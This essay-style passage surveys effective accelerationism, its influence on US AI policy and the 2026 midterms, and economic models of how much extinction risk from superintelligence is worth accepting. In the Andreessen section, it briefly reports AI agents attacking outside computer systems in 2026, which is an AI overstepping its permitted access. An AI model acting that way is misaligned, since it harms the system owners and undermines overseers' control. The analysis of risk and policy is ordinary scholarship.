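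Torres is more persuasive on consent. Alexander's allies imagine people willingly handing power to virtuous machines, and Torres objects that they have not thought through how this would happen when most people do not want it. Torres claims that practically all 8.3 billion people are opposed but cites no survey, and the advocates have not asked people whether they want it either.

Prominent AI researchers also reject the idea of a successor. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, has warned that some people would be happy to see machines replace humanity, which he considers one of the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky campaigns for a halt mainly because he expects any superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone and leave nothing of value in their place. Altman wrote in 2017 that people would either bring machine intelligence into being and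 then fade away, or merge with it. He hoped for the merger, which is close to what More had expected in 1996.

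## Effective accelerationism and its political influence, 2022 to 2026

The Extropians said they favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies. The effective accelerationists shared their hope of spreading intelligence to the stars, but thought the technology industry had become far too cautious. Their movement, usually written e/acc, began partly as a joke on Twitter in May 2022. Within three years, investors who sympathised with it were advising the White House. President Donald Trump repealed federal rules on AI, as they had wanted. But states kept passing their own, and by October 2026 nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

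### The older accelerationists

The critic Benjamin Noys (2025), an opponent of accelerationism, recalls in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* coining the term more than ten years earlier for people who hoped to reach a society beyond capitalism by embracing technology.

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described markets and machines as a single process that reinforces itself and will eventually run without people. He welcomed this and had no wish to move beyond capitalism. He later wrote in favour of replacing democracy with states run like companies. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek took the opposite political side in a 2013 manifesto, arguing that capitalism holds technology back. They wanted to use automation and economic planning to free people from work.

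Noys complains that the left-wing accelerationists mostly replaced a fear of technology with a love of it. In his view, accelerationists turn technology into a mythical force, which distracts them from asking who controls it. He thinks the right-wing version has lasted better, and counts e/acc as part of it. (Far-right terrorists also call themselves accelerationists, but they mean that they want to speed up social conflict.)

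The founders of e/acc took from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but their followers did not necessarily share his politics. In an informal Twitter poll mentioned in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right.

### From physics to a duty

The main founder called himself Beff Jezos, after Jeff Bezos of Amazon. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then he was running Extropic, which designs computer chips for AI and had raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. He therefore stood to gain from faster AI development, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

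He and another anonymous writer set out that argument in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They begin with "dissipative adaptation", an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England. When an outside source such as sunlight keeps supplying energy, matter can rearrange itself so that it absorbs and uses up more of that energy. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, which roughly means spreading the energy out until it can do no more work.

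Effective accelerationists then argue that life captures energy and copies itself, and that intelligence helps living things find more energy. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms made of many people, and they compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful of these organisms, so the whole economy behaves like a mind. Regulators cannot steer something so complex because their models of it are too simple. Effective accelerationists conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

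The physics supports much less than this. England's work builds on a theorem by Gavin Crooks, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely its reversal becomes, and the ratio grows exponentially. That helps to explain why a broken egg does not reassemble itself. But the theorem does not rank different forward processes, such as fast and slow growth of a civilisation, and it cannot be used to determine how fast a change should happen. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calls the e/acc version "somewhat memetically sticky", meaning that it spreads easily.

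A larger problem is that even if the universe did favour growth, people would need a separate reason to think growth is good, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* offers only the universe's "will". A reader made this point in a comment below the post by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. The argument also does not clearly explain why anyone should join e/acc, since inevitable growth would not need supporters. If people can slow growth down, they have to choose whether to do so, and physics cannot settle that choice.

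The founders' better argument does not depend on thermodynamics. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that a population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness. The founders say a society should likewise try many things at once and let the market pick what works. This is a good argument for letting a hundred companies try different drugs, because one can fail without ruining the others, but a poor one for taking chances with a technology that might harm everyone at once, since nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

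Verdon and some of his allies call themselves post-humanists. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they would accept machines as humanity's successors. They also argue that people need not fear a takeover by unconscious machines, because conscious ones would outcompete them, but they give no evidence that consciousness is an advantage. When speaking more seriously, both founders have said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, though they object to fear as the main guide to policy.

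### *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*

The New Atlantis lists Marc Andreessen among e/acc's early admirers. He put Beff Jezos first on the list of "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023.

Andreessen claims that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited. Technological growth has plainly made people better off, since people were poor almost everywhere until the eighteenth century. But several of his examples of technology solving problems, including vaccines, the internet and the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, also depended on governments or charities.

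He then argues that markets are the best way to produce technology. Knowledge about what people want is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no central planner can collect it, but prices pass it on automatically. He calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors and their companies keep only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations create. The rest goes to everyone else, and he therefore calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

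Nordhaus measured how producers and customers divide the gains, but his figure leaves out harm to third parties, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), economists who oppose growth as a goal, criticise the same weakness in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They find e/acc's faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology, and compare it to managing twenty-first-century machines with an eighteenth-century economic system. The comparison is unfair to Andreessen in one respect, because he accepts that profits should help pay for welfare and basic research. But he proposes no way to make an AI company pay for damage it does to third parties.

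His claim about jobs has a similar gap. He says that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading, guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The principle implies that people would still have something to sell in a world of much more capable machines, but they might not earn enough to live on.

Andreessen also says that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and calls preventable deaths that result from it "a form of murder". It is reasonable to worry that delay will lead to deaths, but delay can also save lives. If a year's delay meant that a million people died who could have lived, it would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about one in 8,000. Nobody knows the real figures, and Andreessen does not offer any. In an essay of June 2023 he had dismissed the danger because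 AI is not alive and so does not want anything. But AI can do harm without being alive, as OpenAI agents did when they attacked outside computer systems in 2026.

In the manifesto he lists "existential risk" among his enemies, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, yet he describes those who hold the ideas as "captured" and suffering from resentment. This lets him diagnose them instead of answering their arguments, which seems inconsistent with his praise for free debate and for challenging experts.

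Andreessen expects a population of 50 billion or more, and goods as cheap as pencils once energy and intelligence become "too cheap to meter", the phrase Lewis Strauss used about atomic power. Meyer was right to call this utopian, though Andreessen denies being a utopian and says he takes people as they are. An important difference from Verdon's vision is that Andreessen insists machines will always work for people, and he does not discuss machines replacing them.

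### Three texts compared

Andreessen's critics disagree with one another almost as much as with him. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared his manifesto with one text from each of two groups of critics. To represent people who fear extinction, they used *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation is now called. To represent people concerned with present harms, they used the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. They analysed each text using four sets of questions.

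| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligence probably destroys humanity | Endless growth and material abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order | Governments restrain the AI labs | Entrepreneurs lead, and markets reward merit | Communities share power and researchers pay them for their part |
| Science and technology | AI takes research out of human hands | The only lasting source of progress | Useful only when it meets a community's needs |
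| What people can do | Agree on a worldwide "off switch" | Clear away obstacles to innovation | Organise, and refuse to build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic. Each presents one outcome as certain unless people adopt its remedy, and this narrows the choice of policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer regulators to watch what AI systems do and adjust the rules as they learn.

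The finding about narrow choices is useful, but "deterministic" is too strong. MIRI wants governments to stop superintelligence and DAIR wants people to refuse to build harmful systems, so neither thinks society can only adapt. Even Andreessen quotes the physicist David Deutsch saying that the future is "open, not predetermined", and he lists enemies, which suggests he thinks people could stand in the way. One text is also a small sample of a movement. Oldenburg and Papyshev found similar assumptions in government policies, but they say they do not know how the ideas got there.

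### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought the direction of progress matters as much as its speed, and he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in ten.

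He called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, such as vaccines, indoor air filters, secure software and encryption. A society with good defences would have less need for a powerful government to keep it safe. In January 2025 he added, as a fallback, that governments should be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if the danger became acute.

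Tools for defence are often hard to tell from tools for attack. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps both the company that wants to fix them and the criminal who wants to use them. Defenders may also need years to install a protection that attackers can get round in days. Still, Buterin showed that someone can share nearly all of Andreessen's hopes and also want a way to slow AI development. The economist Tyler Cowen and the businessman Patrick Collison had made a more modest case in 2019, calling for a new academic study of how progress happens.

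### The investors turn to Trump

Two weeks after Andreessen published his manifesto, President Joe Biden ordered companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The order covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Investors complained that it would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers, over new ones.

In June 2024 the investor David Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that reportedly brought in about $12 million. In July Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, announced they would support Trump too. They objected to Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency, and to a proposed tax on very rich people's unrealised capital gains. The encyclopaedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a *New York Times* report that the tax proposal led Andreessen to change sides. Elon Musk spent more than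 $250 million on the election.

The tax would have cost Andreessen a lot of money whatever he believed about AI, and cryptocurrency firms had their own dispute with Biden's regulators. Belief in acceleration may have made the switch easier, but these men had enough financial and business reasons to switch without it.

Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI policy. The new vice president, JD Vance, had worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm, and Thiel had given $15 million to support his Senate campaign. The investor Jim O'Neill, whom The New Atlantis also listed as an e/acc sympathiser, became deputy health secretary in June 2025.

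### Federal orders and state laws

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and three days later told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In Paris that February, Vance told other governments that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In July, the White House published a plan that included faster permits for data centres.

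The accelerationists had already won an important victory in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta had all opposed it. Their larger aim was for the federal government to override state AI laws, since a company might otherwise have to follow fifty sets of rules, which is a real problem for small firms. But Congress had no national law to replace them, so overriding them would have left most AI development without specific rules.

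In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Many Republicans wanted states to keep their power to protect children and musicians from AI. Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn with a defence bill, but failed. A president cannot repeal state laws by himself, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that had them.

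The lobbying weakened some state AI laws, but states kept passing them. Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December after lawmakers agreed to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes an Illinois law from that month as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

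Many companies gained from federal policy. The day after his inauguration, Trump hosted OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Nvidia was later allowed to sell more powerful chips to China. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic won its contract even though it wanted stricter rules than the others did, so a company did not have to be accelerationist to benefit.

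Trump's policy was also far from the free market that Andreessen had praised. The government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, raised tariffs and demanded a share of Nvidia's sales in China. Trump adopted the accelerationists' hostility to safety rules but not their objection to officials directing industry.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei publicly warned about the pace of AI, and Trump rejected the idea of an international slowdown. He told Jensen Huang of Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax," according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

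Trump's officials blamed effective altruism for the alarm. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology behind the safety campaign "pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration spread the message through internet memes.

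There was some truth in the charge. Effective altruism had close ties to Anthropic's founders, and its funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But the movement's involvement does not show that the danger is imaginary. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives two other reasons for the campaign, which are fear of losing ground to China and fear that a slowdown would bring down the stock market. Effective altruists were also a convenient target, since about 70 per cent of them lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated. The attack had little visible success. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans, far more people than have ever belonged to the movement, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

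The administration was less united than its slogans suggested. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). A few days later Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that included Vance and the treasury secretary,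 Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

### Campaign money and the elections of 2026

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums. The network wanted light regulation of AI and a national law that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, campaigned for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

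The two networks' main contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future wanted to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent by both sides on Bores, about two-fifths of their total primary spending, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

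After that the networks became more careful. By late October they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and Sledge quotes a campaign-finance researcher who thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The most the networks spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

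AI groups spent $79 million in total, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Some reports give larger figures that include spending by cryptocurrency groups. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. About $170 million of their combined spending came from cryptocurrency groups. A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), explains that such groups can still boast of high success rates because they also give small sums to candidates who are certain to win.

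These results do not prove that AI decided the election. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Democrats won control of Congress for many reasons. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, counts anger about data centres among them. Local votes are clearer evidence because they were directly about data centres. On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many of these voters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, not superintelligence.

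Opposition to the speed of AI development was broader. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. The musician Grimes, who knew the e/acc founders, had warned them in 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and would drive the public to demand regulation.

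### Is it technofascism?

Some critics call the alliance between technology investors and Trump "technofascism". The historian Janis Mimura used the term in a 2011 book about Japan in the 1930s and 1940s, where engineers and officials planned an industrial economy for war and ran it without democratic control. In February 2025 the *New Yorker* writer Kyle Chayka applied it to Musk's power over federal agencies.

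The label has some basis. Land rejects democracy, Thiel has doubted that democracy and freedom are compatible, and Andreessen honours both Land and Marinetti. Noys sees the Italian Futurists as a warning about where accelerationism may lead, because both movements mythologized technology. He thinks the differences between the Italian and Russian Futurists matter less than what they shared.

Historians usually define fascism more narrowly. Robert Paxton's definition includes a mass party of militant nationalists that gives up democratic liberties and uses violence to cleanse the nation. Emilio Gentile, who has written extensively on Mussolini's Italy, argued in 2019 that calling present-day politicians fascists empties the word of its historical meaning. E/acc is not fascist by these tests, since it has no party or militia and its followers split between left and right. The comparison with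 Mimura's Japanese planners is also weak, because e/acc's founders think nobody can plan an economy.

The critics have a stronger case about unelected power. A small number of investors helped pay for a president's campaign, and some of them or their colleagues then took posts where they could shape rules for companies they had invested in. "Oligarchy", or rule by a rich few, describes this better than "fascism", but it is still an overstatement because the same people can lose a Senate vote by 99 to 1.

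## How beliefs about the future change the risk people accept

Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder depends on how many lives he expects AI to save. Someone who expects less from AI has less reason to accept its dangers. Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect is, and a philosopher and an economist have built detailed models based on it.

### The size of the promise

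Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years. A doctor offers a treatment that will either kill the patient at once or extend the rest of the patient's life to L years. A patient who wants as many years as possible on average should accept if

(1 − x) × L > 40

where x is the chance that the treatment kills. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 40/L, and readers can try their own values of L.

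| Promised remaining life | Highest acceptable chance of death |
|---|---|
| 44 years | 9% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 80 years | 50% |
| 400 years | 90% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

Even someone who thinks the transhumanists are probably wrong can find that their promise largely determines how much risk to accept. Suppose the patient thinks that survivors have a one in ten chance of living 1,400 years and will otherwise live their usual 40. Survivors then live 176 years on average, so the patient should accept up to a 77 per cent risk of death. If the chance of a very long life is only one in a hundred, the limit is still 25 per cent.

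### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered a far larger promise. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That would allow 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each lives for about a century, delaying space settlement by a century loses 10³⁸ lives, which gives the 10²⁹ a second mentioned earlier. The lower figure, 10¹³ a second, assumes only ten billion biological people around each star.

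Despite these figures, Bostrom concluded that anyone who counts all possible future people should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as ten million years of delay. By the same calculation, people should wait 10,000 years to remove a thousandth of a percentage point of risk. This assumes that waiting makes people safer and that nothing else destroys them in the meantime.

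The argument also assumes that creating a happy person is as good as helping one who already exists, which many philosophers deny. Bostrom considered their view in the same essay. If only existing people count, and none of them will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. He thought this loss was comparable in scale to world poverty or disease. But if some people now alive could survive long enough to benefit, speed matters to them, because with slower progress they will die of old age first.

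### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom works out this second case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never, the highest acceptable risk is 97 per cent, as shown in the last row of the table above.

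He then considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. The best delay depends on the initial risk and how fast it falls. A yearly fall of 10 per cent is relative, so a 50 per cent risk drops to 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
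| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If a launch initially has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting one year reduces it by about five percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but each of them would have had a 50 per cent chance of dying in a launch anyway, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, a launch still has about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone, but waiting another year would do more harm than good, so that is the best time to launch.

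The highest acceptable risk and the best launch date both depend heavily on how much people value distant years. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the year before, and the risk never falls, the highest acceptable risk under Bostrom's formula is about 44 per cent instead of 97. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the same discount raises the best delay from nothing to 29 years. But if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

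In his later models, researchers learn fastest once they can test the finished system. In many of these models, the best course is to build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

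Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not support any particular policy on its own. In the comments on the paper, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. One of Anthropic's founders summarised the paper in his newsletter under a heading that ended "so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). This shows that people at Anthropic knew the argument, but not that it changed any decision there.

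The models depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest version would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also rejects the view that about seventy years is a full life and more adds little. People who hold this view should want a much longer delay, even if they agree with him about everything else.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

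Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, started with money instead of years. Jones, an economist at Stanford, measured how good a person's life is with the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is yearly consumption, with the American average today set at 1. Death has a score of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, which has no upper limit, but when γ is above 1, nobody's score can exceed ū, however rich they get.

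Jones chose ū so that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year, in line with the values American policymakers use. With this ū and a γ of 2, an average American scores 6 and an infinitely rich one scores 7.

In the first version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Running it for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have run a total risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the threshold falls to five times yearly consumption. A year of life is already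 worth more than that, so nobody should start.

In his second version, people face a risk of extinction only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that people would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
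|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Extra money is worth less as people get richer, but a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects depending on whether AI lengthens life. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, it lowers the maximum acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if the death rate halves. The second result seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, mainly because Jones compares using AI with never using it, so refusing it deprives every later generation of longer lives. Bostrom compared reaching the same future sooner or later. Jones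 accepts that waiting may be better if safety work can reduce the risk.

His model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, because they gain less from extra money. Founders of AI companies are very rich, so wealth alone cannot explain why they would accept a large risk. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) suggested, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" A founder who expects AI to defeat ageing would not need an unusual taste for risk to accept a large one. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) used a simpler model and found that risks of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks.

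The same economics supports spending heavily on safety. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) found that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the danger was justified in most of the cases Jones tried, even when he gave no weight to the welfare of future generations.

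### Where the probabilities come from

Jones and Bostrom assume levels of extinction risk rather than measure them. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and Bostrom tries every level from 1 to 99 per cent. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes strong disagreement among experts over whether the danger exists.

Breaking the problem into parts still leaves guesswork. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) discusses a proposal to assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then examine each way people might be saved. If there are four independent ways, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of disaster is about 6 per cent. It rises to about 66 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance of failing. Reasonable people could hold either view, and most of the limits in Jones's second table lie between the two results.

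The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström refuses to make such calculations, arguing that a world with superintelligence is too unfamiliar to model reliably and that figures would only add "quasi-precision". But people who decide whether to build the technology still have to judge the danger, and a calculation at least exposes their assumptions to criticism.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction Aaronson would accept because AI might save people from other dangers. Aaronson sets it at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time, because if every new model carried a separate 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

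Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists thought it very unlikely and went ahead. The report on the question, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable".

### Gains without a limit

If a promised reward has no upper limit, even a small chance of it can outweigh any danger. In 2003 Bostrom argued that forecasts of technology are so unreliable that nobody should give people then alive less than about a 1 per cent chance of surviving to the age of space settlement. If the reward is a billion years of life, a 1 per cent chance of it is worth ten million years on average. Under the formula at the start of this section, a 99.9996 per cent risk of death is then acceptable. Doubt about forecasts is a good reason not to rule out such a future, but it is a poor reason to let a small chance of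 that future determine how much risk to accept.

Huge possible losses cause the same problem in the other direction. Häggström points out that some of Bostrom's estimates of future lives are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Anyone who took these figures literally would have to avoid even crossing a street, because the chance that doing so starts a chain of events ending in catastrophe may be greater than 10⁻³⁰.

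Jones finds it unappealing that his model, with γ at 1 or below, implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in return for infinite wealth. He prefers values above 1, which set an upper limit on how good a life can be. But if a limit applies to the whole world's welfare, saving a second planet full of people may count for almost nothing once the first is safe. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that avoids both problems, so a very large number on either side should not settle the argument by itself.

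### Accepting a risk for other people

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save the family in the back seat five minutes by jumping a drawbridge as it opens, with a 1 per cent chance of killing them. The family would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody whether they accept the risks of AI development.

The main weakness of Bostrom's comparison with surgery is that a patient normally decides only for himself, while a launch would affect eight billion people at once, including healthy people who would refuse. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

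In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though no existing institution could hold a vote on that scale. This standard is weaker than the one in medicine, where each patient can say no. If everyone had that right over large projects, one objector could stop any of them.

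Supporters of faster AI development can reasonably answer that waiting also harms people without their consent, such as a dying woman who would gladly take the chance. But she would die of her illness if nobody acted, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might have lived for decades. How much this difference matters depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

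Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains that contractualists judge an act by whether one could justify it to the people it affects. This standard allows some risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, notes that even driving to work endangers strangers, and asks what society owes to people severely harmed by useful activities. Drivers can insure themselves and pay their victims, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

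In both Bostrom's and Jones's models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that many people see the two differently. Most would be horrified by a plan to kill 800 million people so that the rest could live longer. If extinction is worse still, because it also ends the human future, the models set the acceptable risk too high.

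Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He thinks an ordinary person offered life to the age of 1,000 would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, though he cites no survey. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, a bet that breaks even in the opening example.

### Taking risks without a calculation

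People can also accept a danger because they think nobody can prevent it. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, observes that many leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable. Suppose a company believes that a rival will soon build a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster. If the company's own system would be equally dangerous and would replace the rival's, the company can tell itself that it adds no risk, and it no longer needs to promise any benefit to justify the danger.

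In 2019 Sam Altman said that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Nuclear excavation counts against this as a general rule, because engineers could dig craters with hydrogen bombs but the American government stopped paying for it. Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so, if each company speeds up because it expects the others to.

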